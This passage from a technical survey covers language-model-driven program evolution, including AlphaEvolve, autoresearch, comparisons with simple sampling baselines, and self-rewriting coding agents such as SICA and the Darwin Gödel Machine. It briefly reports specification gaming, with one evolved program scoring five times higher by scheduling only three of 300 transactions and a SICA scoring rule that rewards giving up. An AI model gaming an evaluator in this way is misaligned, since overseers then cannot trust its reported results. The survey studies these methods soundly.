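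The model can also introduce standard techniques. When AlphaEvolve worked on matrix multiplication, its edits added random noise, a penalty for large values and settings that rose and fell in cycles. These are common in machine learning, but random mutation would have to assemble each one piece by piece.

The disadvantage is the computation needed to write each variant. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of searching for a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. Adding a link and checking the result takes almost no time, so an ordinary search can test thousands or even millions of times as many candidates as one that calls a language model for each.

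They suggest that searching among programs may compensate for this, because the best network has a short description as code, while many local optima may not. AlphaEvolve can also evolve a program that searches for networks. One call to the model then produces a search method, which might test millions of networks in 100 seconds and is scored by the best one it finds.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

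AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, appeared in 2023 and found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one Python function of up to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Test of one variant | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
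| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Benefit from larger models | none | yes |
| Information in the prompt | earlier solutions | also results, instructions and background |
| Scores | one | several |

A user gives AlphaEvolve a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores it. Comments in the code mark the regions that the model may change. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle, with many copies running at once:

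```
parent, examples = programs chosen from the database
prompt = parent + examples + their scores + instructions
edit = the language model's reply
child = parent with the edit applied
scores = evaluate(child)
add child and its scores to the database
```

One published prompt contains two versions of a program that learns to classify images, an earlier one with an average score of 0.513 and the current one, which scores 0.624, along with a request for a new idea. The model outputs each edit as the exact code to find and the code to replace it with. If the program is very short, the model can rewrite all of it instead. In the 2025 system, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied most of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.

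A full test of a variant can take about 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can test in stages and drop variants that do badly in the early stages, as in racing.

The database combines ideas from islands and MAP-Elites, so a variant can survive without beating the best program so far. Users can also score programs on several measures. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results even when the user cares about only one of the measures, perhaps because the prompts then contain more varied examples.

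### Matrix multiplication

The usual method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating each 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks lets you apply his method twice, for a total of 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

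It did this by evolving a program that searches for multiplication methods. Each program was scored on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and the share of random starting points from which it got there. The share let selection favor better programs even when the lowest number had not improved. The evaluator also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number before checking the method, so small numerical errors could not produce a false success. The new results took 15 successive mutations.

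The record excludes some earlier methods that used fewer than 49 multiplications. Some of these do not work on blocks, so they cannot speed up the multiplication of larger matrices. Another, found by an earlier DeepMind system, uses 47 but is for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Applied repeatedly to blocks, the new method multiplies two 1,024×1,024 complex matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It has no practical advantage for real numbers, because each of its complex multiplications takes at least three real ones.

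AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, it only matched the existing records of 23 and 93 scalar multiplications.

### Other mathematical results

The first report also covered more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Some improvements were very small. For one problem posed by Paul Erdős, the best upper bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

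Georgiev and colleagues later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures too. It again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. This is better evidence than a list of successes, although the researchers chose the problems and one researcher, Adam Zsolt Wagner, also helped develop AlphaEvolve. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably unsuitable for problems that need a deep new insight.

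How people set up a problem strongly affected the results. One task was to place as many cylinders as possible so that they all touch each other. Counting the contacts would have produced the plateaus that Minsky described, because moving two cylinders closer doesn't raise the score until they touch. A score based on distances worked better and faster.

Hints also improved AlphaEvolve's results. One problem asked it to leave out as many points as possible from a grid of q² points while preserving a certain property. At first it left out only about q log q points. When the researchers told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, it soon found ways to do so. For q = 10,201, that is roughly a million points instead of 94,000, ignoring constant factors. Nobody can give such a hint for a problem whose answer is unknown. AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote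 the instructions.

Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts working for many months to find the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. The computation can be cheap. On one fairly easy problem, a small language model needed about twice as many calls as a large one, but its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower. Beating the published record cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the small model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

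Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has helped solve several Erdős problems and improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling-salesman problem.

### Savings inside Google

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own software and chips.

| Target | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | recovers 0.7% of computing capacity | on recent workloads kept out of the search, then after deployment |
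| A kernel for multiplying matrices in Gemini's training | 23% faster on average, cutting training time by 1% | half of the input sizes kept out of the search |
| A kernel for the attention step of a language model | 32% faster | on random inputs, then by human experts |
| An arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | removed unnecessary bits | by formal checks and the chip's designers |

The scheduling improvement is a short formula that gives each available machine a score. If a job would use a share c of the machine's free processing capacity and a share m of its free memory, then

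```
score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)
```

A machine scores −3 if the job would use half its free processing capacity and half its free memory, and −5.8 if the job would use half the free processing capacity but only a tenth of the free memory. The formula therefore avoids using up one resource while the other remains idle. It only ranks machines that have room for the job, so a bad variant could waste capacity but not overload a machine. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had been in use for more than a year.

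The kernel change was similarly safe, because it affected only how the program divides a large multiplication into smaller ones. If making the kernel 23% faster shortens training by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, which is plausible. The circuit change is a weaker result, because other design tools independently found the same saving later in the process.

Outsiders cannot check these savings the way they can check an arrangement of spheres. However, the first two gains were tested on data that the search had not used, and measurements across Google's data centres also showed the scheduling gain.

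Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available on 9 July 2026. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* says that Google supplies the language models, the database and the component that builds prompts, while the customer must supply the evaluator. InfoQ (2026) warns that building a good evaluator takes substantial work.

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) collect results from customers in the release announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of a large model after testing nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its demand forecasts by over 5% after 200 rounds. The announcement does not include the number of other customers who tried the system and gained nothing.

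It also describes a university group for whom AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for human mortality "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The language model had very likely seen that literature in training, even if the group did not supply it, so the result is weak evidence that the search can discover such a formula.

### How far this is self-improvement

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its edits, and one of those edits made Gemini cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains from this feedback loop as moderate and say that each round takes months.

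A 1% saving reduces cost, but it makes the next model better at writing edits only if Google spends it on something that improves the model, such as longer training. People also choose the problems, write the evaluators, design the search procedure and decide which results to use.

AlphaEvolve changes one part of its own search. The language model can suggest instructions for future prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. Novikov and colleagues also propose training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds. This would directly improve the model that writes the variants, but they present it as a next step.

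In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Schmid calls such loops "bounded" because people still control the evaluator. Schmid reserves "recursive" for a system that also makes its own tests harder without being able to cheat on them, which is a stricter condition than compounding requires.

### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch in March 2026. It has no population and no database of diverse programs. A coding agent improves the training script of a small language model, following instructions that a person has written in a text file:

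```
repeat:
    the agent edits the training script
    the script trains a small model for five minutes
    if the validation loss is lower:  keep the edit
    otherwise:                        restore the previous script
```

The agent keeps an edit only if it lowers validation loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts text that it was not trained on. This is strict hill climbing, except that the agent can learn from earlier failures when it chooses the next edit. Because the loop selects edits on the validation text, that text is not a held-out test.

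Garry's List reports that one of Karpathy's charts shows 15 of 83 edits kept (18%) and another shows 29 of 276 (11%). *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in a later two-day experiment the agent made about 700 trials and found 20 improvements (3%). This rate may not be comparable with those in the charts, because Schmid describes the 20 as changes that also worked on a larger model.

Karpathy tested the 20 changes together on a model with 24 layers instead of 12. He measured "time to GPT-2", which nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines as the time eight H100 chips need to train a model that outperforms OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on 22 tests. This time fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

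This is useful evidence because a change kept only because of a lucky five-minute run on the small model would not help the larger one. But it tests all 20 changes as a group, so some of them may do nothing or even harm. In one of the earlier runs, the last change the agent kept only replaced the random seed 42 with 137, so the improvement was luck. Prime Intellect ran a similar search on a larger scale and then removed components one at a time to see which were needed. Some had been making the result worse, and removing them shortened training by about 20 steps. Even the larger model in Karpathy's test is tiny by commercial standards, so the 11% is weak evidence about the largest models.

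In an online discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), Karpathy reported that a second round had cut the time further, to 1.65 hours. For that round, he had told the agent to look for ideas in another project that speeds up the training of small models, so the search still relied on ideas that people had already worked out. The agent tried new network components as well as new settings, and some of them helped.

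Critics in the discussion objected that most of the changes were adjustments to numerical settings, which older automatic methods would have found faster. Karpathy agreed that the agent tends towards such adjustments unless it gets more specific instructions, but pointed out that it can rewrite any part of the code. Another objection was that five-minute runs are too short, because a change that speeds up early learning may limit how good the model eventually becomes. A longer run reveals such a change, but it doesn't recover changes that the loop rejected because they start slowly.

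The discussion also covered a version that ran on 16 chips and could try a dozen edits at once. It reached the same result as one chip in an eighth of the time, and one commenter calculated that it therefore used twice as much computing. Georgiev and colleagues found a similar trade-off with AlphaEvolve. Running more searches in parallel produced a good result sooner but required more calls to the language model, because each search had less time to build on results from the others.

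Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used the loop to run 37 experiments overnight on one of the company's models and reported a 19% gain. He also used a variant of the loop on Shopify's template software, Liquid, and Willison reports that Liquid became 53% faster at reading and displaying templates. Both are single cases, and a programmer or an agent given the same time might have done as well without the loop.

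### Missing comparisons

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, classifies the speed-ups from AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as anecdotes rather than as benchmark results or measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

Novikov and colleagues ran controlled tests in which they removed one part of AlphaEvolve at a time, and the results became worse in every case. In one version, the model always received the original program instead of the improved ones, so it could not build on earlier successes. That comparison supports the use of selection, but it covers only two problems, matrix multiplication and the arrangement of spheres, with three runs for each setting. AlphaEvolve had set records on both, so the tests do not measure how much selection helps on problems where the system did less well.

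Independent comparisons with AlphaEvolve have been difficult because the system was private. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Its developers could run other open systems with the same budget, but for AlphaEvolve they had only the published scores.

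## Experiments comparing evolution with simpler uses of a language model

AlphaEvolve's records do not show what the same language model would have achieved without a database of earlier programs. Since late 2025, several groups have tested this with open-source systems by comparing evolution with simpler methods on the same tasks and with similar budgets.

### Four ways to use the model

| Method | What the model sees | What carries over to the next request |
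|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling, or best-of-N | the task description | nothing |
| Sequential sampling | the task and a few earlier programs | a random choice of programs that ran without errors |
| Refinement | the task, the best program so far and its test results | one program |
| Archive-based evolution | a parent program and several others as "inspirations" | an archive, often divided into islands |

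All four methods return the best program they have tested, but they differ in whether scores also influence which programs the model works on next. In independent and sequential sampling, scores do not affect this choice. Refinement replaces its current program when a new one does better on the tests, so it is hill climbing with a language model writing the variants. Only archive-based evolution can go back to a program that was never the best.

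### The case for an archive

Sakana AI built ShinkaEvolve to match AlphaEvolve's results with far fewer programs. As Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) explain in *ShinkaEvolve*, it chooses each parent with a probability proportional to a weight:

```
weight = s × h
s = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (score − median score)))
h = 1 / (1 + number of offspring so far)
```

The constant λ controls the selection pressure. Suppose the best program has s = 0.9 and eight offspring, while a program with the median score, s = 0.5, has none. Their weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so the median program is five times as likely to be the next parent, whereas hill climbing would always choose the best program.

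ShinkaEvolve also tries to avoid testing near-duplicates. It converts each new program into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code. If the similarity to an existing program exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. ShinkaEvolve also sends more requests to the language models that have produced the largest improvements.

One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result after testing about 150 programs. Lange and colleagues then changed one component at a time. Hill climbing improved quickly but soon reached a plateau, while weighted parent choice kept improving and finished ahead. Always editing the original program did worst. Rejecting near-duplicates helped a lot, but adding a language-model judge to the similarity check made little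 difference.

These experiments support using both selection and an archive, but the published curves cover only circle packing. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern for programs that divide the capacity of a mobile network. With 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method, prompting alone improved little after the first few programs, while all three versions of evolution kept improving.

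### Nine mathematical problems for $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with both kinds of sampling on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and received a prompt with few mathematical hints. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations of one program each. Sequential sampling generated 20 programs at a time, showed the model three random working programs from the previous batch, and started over after ten batches.

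| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
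| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied with it on two. Sequential sampling beat it on four and tied with it on two. ShinkaEvolve beat both simpler methods on three problems, although on circle packing its lead over independent sampling was only 0.15%. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so repeating the runs could change some of these rankings. But the results show no sign of a large, general advantage from the archive.

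The experiments also do not show that sampling can replace AlphaEvolve. On the kissing number problem, which involves fitting equal spheres around a central one, all three methods stayed far below AlphaEvolve's 593. According to Gideoni and colleagues, language models often write out an arrangement directly instead of extending a known one, at least at first. AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

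The simple methods also did well on other kinds of task. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both kinds of sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Gideoni and colleagues also used ten machine-learning competitions, with a 24-hour limit, to compare sampling with AIDE, a system that repeatedly improves and repairs its best program. Sequential sampling did at least as well as AIDE on six competitions, but independent sampling did so on only two. First attempts at these competitions almost never ran without errors, so the model had to be allowed to debug its programs under both sampling methods.

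### Search space and search method

The *search space* is the set of solutions that the evaluator can accept and score, and the *search method* determines which of them to try. All three methods stopped at 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, as AlphaEvolve had, which suggests that the search space limited their results.

The task is to find a function that gives the lowest possible bound. AlphaEvolve's evaluator accepted only functions built from four standard polynomials, but Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling then reached a bound of 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. AlphaEvolve had lowered the previous best bound by about 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by another 0.0039.

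Shrinking the search space had the opposite effect. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed the square equally well, with radii totaling 2.514. People made these changes to the evaluator, which none of the methods could edit.

The method still matters in a better search space. The three methods got different results on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for 11 points placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Sequential sampling did 9% better than independent sampling on this problem.

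The benefit of hints in the prompt can also be mistaken for an advantage of the method. ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt includes the best known result and suggests where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in three of three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that had few hints. This is weak evidence by itself, because if the hints made no difference, four successes in six runs would still split this way a fifth of the time.

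The same expert prompt made both kinds of sampling slightly worse, with totals of 2.626 for independent sampling and 2.621 for sequential. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes their system tended to make. If so, giving every method the same prompt is not enough for a fair comparison, because the prompt was tuned for one of them.

### Agent scaffolds and noisy scores

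An *agent scaffold* is a program that organises several calls to a language model, for example by having one call check another's answer. Gideoni and colleagues compared scaffolds produced by ShinkaEvolve, by an older evolutionary system called ADAS, and by independent sampling. Each search scored its candidates on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, usually asking each question three times.

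The accuracy of the selected scaffolds fell by more than 10% on the 2025 questions, compared with only about 5% for a simple majority vote, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that does not explain why the scaffolds' accuracy fell more. When Gideoni and colleagues repeated the evaluation ten times, the selected scaffolds also scored lower on the 2024 questions, as expected from the winner's curse. ShinkaEvolve's apparent gains shrank, and a run of its scaffold had only a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling.

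Re-testing the top 20% of independently sampled scaffolds before choosing one helped more than evolution had. The chosen scaffold beat all the earlier ones and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### Programming contests with a fixed number of tokens

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave each method 600,000 *tokens* per problem, counting all the text the model read and wrote. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this cost about $4. The 40 problems came from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest tasks with no known exact solution, such as planning a patrol route for a car with a camera. Each search could test its programs on five public cases, and hidden cases decided the final score.

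| Method | Average score | Programs tested per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent refinement | 1560 | 54 |
| FlashEvolve | 1542 | 41 |
| Sequential refinement | 1458 | 36 |
| AIDE | 1429 | 47 |
| Best-of-N | 1426 | 96 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | 1402 | 27 |

Independent refinement improves a program for up to six turns, then starts again from the task description. It beat best-of-N by 133 points and an adaptation of ShinkaEvolve made for this experiment (the *port*) by 158. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance. Best-of-N and the port were too close to rank, because three runs per method are only enough to reliably detect differences of about 61 points or more.

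The port tested few programs because it used about 22,000 tokens on average for each one, compared with 11,000 for independent refinement and 6,000 for best-of-N. Other programs from the archive took up almost half of each editing prompt, and a fifth of the editing requests produced nothing to test.

Cost explains only part of the port's lower score. In an earlier round of the study, Xu and colleagues doubled the port's budget. It then tested 47 programs, compared with 39 for FlashEvolve on the original budget, but still scored 108 points lower. A port of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that reproduces AlphaEvolve's loop with islands and MAP-Elites, also finished 207 points behind independent refinement in a comparison with 50 public cases.

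FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' own method, also uses short refinement attempts, but later ones usually start from the best program found so far. An attempt stops when it no longer makes progress, and the search may then prompt the language model for a different algorithm. None of these extra rules produced a clear gain over independent refinement.

The advantage over best-of-N is less certain outside ALE-Bench. On ten contests held after the model's published knowledge cutoff, best-of-N averaged 75.2% of the best result on each case, independent refinement 73.2%, and the port 62.1%. On ALE-Bench, independent refinement led best-of-N by 78 points with GPT-5.2 but by only 25 with Gemini 3 Flash, a lead too small to be conclusive. FlashEvolve beat the port on both of the other benchmarks Xu and colleagues tried, but its leads over best-of-N there could have been due to chance.

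### How the choice of budget changes the result

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they hold equal, such as the number of programs or the number of tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, re-analysed 600 runs of OpenEvolve and two other evolutionary systems. These systems used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, about six times as many as an independent sample. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times the computation.

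With equal token budgets, evolution's advantage was 5% or less on 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution led by 23% to 28%. Gideoni and colleagues also found that independent sampling did worst on that problem. Repeatedly improving a good arrangement seems to help there, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt was often nearly as good.

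The largest apparent advantage came from a program that skipped most of its task. The task was to schedule 300 database transactions, and one evolutionary system scored five times as high as sampling by scheduling only three of them. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the lead fell to 2%.

Comparing methods by token count has its own bias, because model providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. In Xu and colleagues' earlier tests, 600,000 tokens cost $6.11 for best-of-N but $3.56 for the ShinkaEvolve port, which used more of them to read archived programs. Equal spending would therefore have given the port about 1.7 times as many tokens as best-of-N. Even with twice as many tokens, however, the port did not catch up with FlashEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues matched spending in dollars and also found sampling competitive.

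Evolution can also be made cheaper. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) modifies OpenEvolve to request several different programs in one reply, so that the model reads the archived programs only once. This reduced the cost by 71% on average for the same number of tested programs. TurboEvolve also ranked first on 15 of 16 task-model combinations when every method had the same dollar budget. Its main comparison included only other evolutionary systems, so it doesn't show whether evolution beats plain sampling or refinement.

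### Short runs, single runs and default settings

An archive takes time to become useful. Xu and colleagues' port had an archive with room for 40 programs but tested only 27 per problem, so choosing parents well could have little effect. Its results were still improving as the budget grew when the experiment ended. In the token comparison by Oved and colleagues, evolution was also still improving at the cutoff, while doubling the number of independent samples improved results by less than 4%. Longer runs might therefore favour evolution. However, Gideoni and colleagues cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at a cost of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

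Comparing methods on a single run each can rank them in the wrong order. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks. On a task about the cost of sending data between cloud services, EvoX had the lowest expected score from one run but the highest from the best of 40. OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. Because the ranking depends on the number of runs, even a precise average over single runs may not identify the best system for someone who plans to run it many times.

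Default settings and starting programs also affect the results. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted ShinkaEvolve because its defaults were not competitive on their problems, while Xu and colleagues mostly kept the defaults. They also started every search from the task description, so their port of ShinkaEvolve had to write its own first working program, which took 279,000 tokens on one problem. Lange and colleagues started their ALE-Bench runs from strong programs by another agent and improved those programs' scores by about 2.3%. Xu and colleagues' results therefore don't show how well ShinkaEvolve improves code that is already good.

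Most of these groups were testing methods they had designed, which gave them more reason to tune their own method than its competitors. But some details make the results more credible. Robert Lange, who led the development of ShinkaEvolve, helped Gideoni and colleagues with their ShinkaEvolve runs. Xu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance and reported that FlashEvolve did not beat the simpler form of refinement. However, they had developed FlashEvolve on ten of the 40 ALE-Bench problems. It led best-of-N by 260 points on those ten and by 67 on the other 30, where the lead could have been due to chance.

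### Archives and selection

Refinement is hill climbing, so its success is evidence against large archives, not against selection. Comparing it with best-of-N does not isolate the effect of selection, because refinement also shows the model its test results. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this feedback by hiding everything except the number of valid cases and the total score. With the reduced feedback, independent refinement fully repaired partly failing programs on the next turn 36% of the time, down from 52%. Final scores fell by only 13 to 42 points, which could be due to chance. Detailed error messages therefore help with repairs but probably do not account for most of refinement's lead over best-of-N.

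In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested archives more directly. They started with a hill climber that always edits the best program so far, then added the parts of OpenEvolve one at a time. The study covered 12 combinations of a model and a mathematical problem and used more than three million model replies.

Choosing parents from several of the best programs, instead of only the best, brought no significant gain on any of the 12. The highest-ranked variant chose a random earlier program as the parent 20% of the time, but its advantage over hill climbing was no longer significant after correcting for the number of variants tested. The full OpenEvolve design ranked last. Each method had the same number of replies within a combination, so the result does not depend on counting OpenEvolve's longer prompts against its budget.

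Gupta and colleagues did find that selection between whole runs helped. They simulated starting 12 runs with different search methods and stopping the weakest at three checkpoints until one remained. The average score was 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for five hill-climbing runs with the same total budget. This method, a form of racing, works because a run's score at the halfway point is a good predictor of its final score.

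*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compared hill climbing with repeated edits of the original program. At each step of hill climbing, the model generates 64 or 512 edits of the current program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as well. Hill climbing did better on circle packing and reached the best result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, while the methods tied on sums and differences of sets. All methods used the same number of model replies, and hill climbing differed from repeated editing only in which program was edited. This is fairly clean evidence that selection can help, though each comparison had only three runs.

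The climber's best circle packing, 2.635983, also equals ShinkaEvolve's result to the precision reported above. Differences in model and number of attempts may explain why hill climbing did so well here but reached a plateau in the ablation. Beck and colleagues used about 7,000 replies from a small open model, while ShinkaEvolve tested about 150 programs and could use larger models. An archive may reduce the number of tests needed without leading to a better final program, which would matter most when each test takes a lot of time or computation.

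Records of evolutionary runs suggest why short refinement attempts can compete. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 runs of 100 iterations each, across four systems. The best program was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the other iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. About 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier, so keeping old programs did not prevent the search from repeating itself.

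A search that keeps only one program can get stuck on a bad one, as FlashEvolve did on one ALE-Bench problem, where it scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In each of those nine, its first incumbent passed none of the public cases. The acceptance rule required a strictly better result, so other programs that passed none could not replace it. Attempts that started from this program also stopped after two turns without improvement. In the main experiment, FlashEvolve averaged 625 points on the problem, while independent refinement, which starts every new attempt from the task description, averaged 1,433.

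## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own code

In the searches compared above, selection never changed the process that wrote the variants. If the programs being selected write the variants themselves, a better program may also write better variants. But a change that damages a program's ability to edit code also damages the variants it writes, which can hurt the search.

### Programs that make their own offspring

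Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis proposed applying evolution to the procedures that alter programs, then to the procedures that alter those, and so on. Around 2001 Lee Spector built a related working system called Pushpop. Its programs were written in Push, a language that treats code as data, so a program could assemble a child while it worked on its problem. Pushpop had no built-in mutation or crossover.

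The easiest child for a program to produce is an exact copy of itself, so Spector barred exact copies from the next generation. Even so, Pushpop solved only simple problems. Random programs rarely contain useful code for altering programs, so the search had to find a way to vary programs before it could improve them.

Language models removed this obstacle, because even the first version of an agent can make sensible edits. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and three colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. It starts with a short program, the improver, and then applies the improver to its own code:

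```
improver(solution, score):
    ask the language model for several new versions of solution
    return the version with the highest score

new improver = improver(improver, average score of the
                        solutions that an improver produces)
```

With GPT-4, the rewritten improvers did better on average than the original, and some used genetic algorithms or simulated annealing. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell.

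STOP scores an improver by how well it improves programs, which is closer to the goal than a test of ordinary coding. But Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) point out in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that STOP worked only on algorithmic puzzles and could not handle general software tasks.

### SICA

Robeyns and colleagues built SICA, a full coding agent that can edit all of its own code. In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes the next version. This is hill climbing in which the incumbent writes the challenger. The score for each task also rewards low cost and speed:

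```
utility = 0.5  × benchmark score
        + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10)
        + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)
```

Neither of the last two terms can fall below zero, and running out of time halves an agent's utility. The formula allows a degenerate solution in which an agent gives up at once and scores about 0.5 on every task. The starting agent's averages give a score of about 0.59 before any penalties for running out of time. SICA did not adopt the degenerate solution, but a weaker starting agent might have.

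The main test was 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's success rate rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The rate fluctuated along the way and was 47% in round 9 but 27% in round 13. The 36-point gain is about four standard errors, so chance does not explain it, although 53% is the highest of 16 scores and probably slightly overstates the true success rate.

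Much of the early gain came from faster file editing. The starting agent could only overwrite whole files, and it had five minutes per task. SICA improved very little on mathematics and science questions, which the language model already answered well on its own. Robeyns and colleagues also found that the first few ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor start could spoil a run.

The SICA experiment had no control condition in which the original agent wrote every new version. It therefore shows that an agent can improve its own code, but not whether those improvements helped it make further improvements.

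### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof that a Gödel machine requires with tests on coding tasks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with an agent that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Its language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search then repeated this cycle:

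```
archive = [starting agent]
repeat until there have been 80 new agents:
    parent   = agent drawn from the archive
    proposal = one improvement, based on the log of a failed task
    child    = parent's edit of its own code, following the proposal
    score the child on coding tasks
    if the child runs and can still edit code:
        add it to the archive
```

A separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent's failure by reading the log, the parent's code and the hidden tests for the failed task. It then describes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer, and the parent implements it.

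A child does not have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Scores matter when the search chooses parents, because an agent with score s and c working children has this weight:

```
weight = sigmoid(10 × (s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)
sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))
```

| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |

If the archive held only these three agents, the search would choose the first 84% of the time and each of the others about 8% of the time. So the search is about as likely to choose a good agent that already has nine children as an agent with no children that solves only a fifth of its tasks.

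The fixed midpoint of 50% makes selection pressure depend on how good the agents are. A rise from 20% to 30% multiplies an agent's weight by 2.5, while a rise from 70% to 80% multiplies it by only 1.08. With a stronger language model, the formula would barely distinguish good agents from very good ones. ShinkaEvolve's weight has the same form, but it compares each score with the archive's median instead of a fixed 50%.

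Testing takes up much of the budget, so the search tests agents in stages. On SWE-bench, every new agent attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check whether it can still edit code. Agents that pass this check attempt another 50. An agent that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts 140 more, for a total of 200.

### Results and controls

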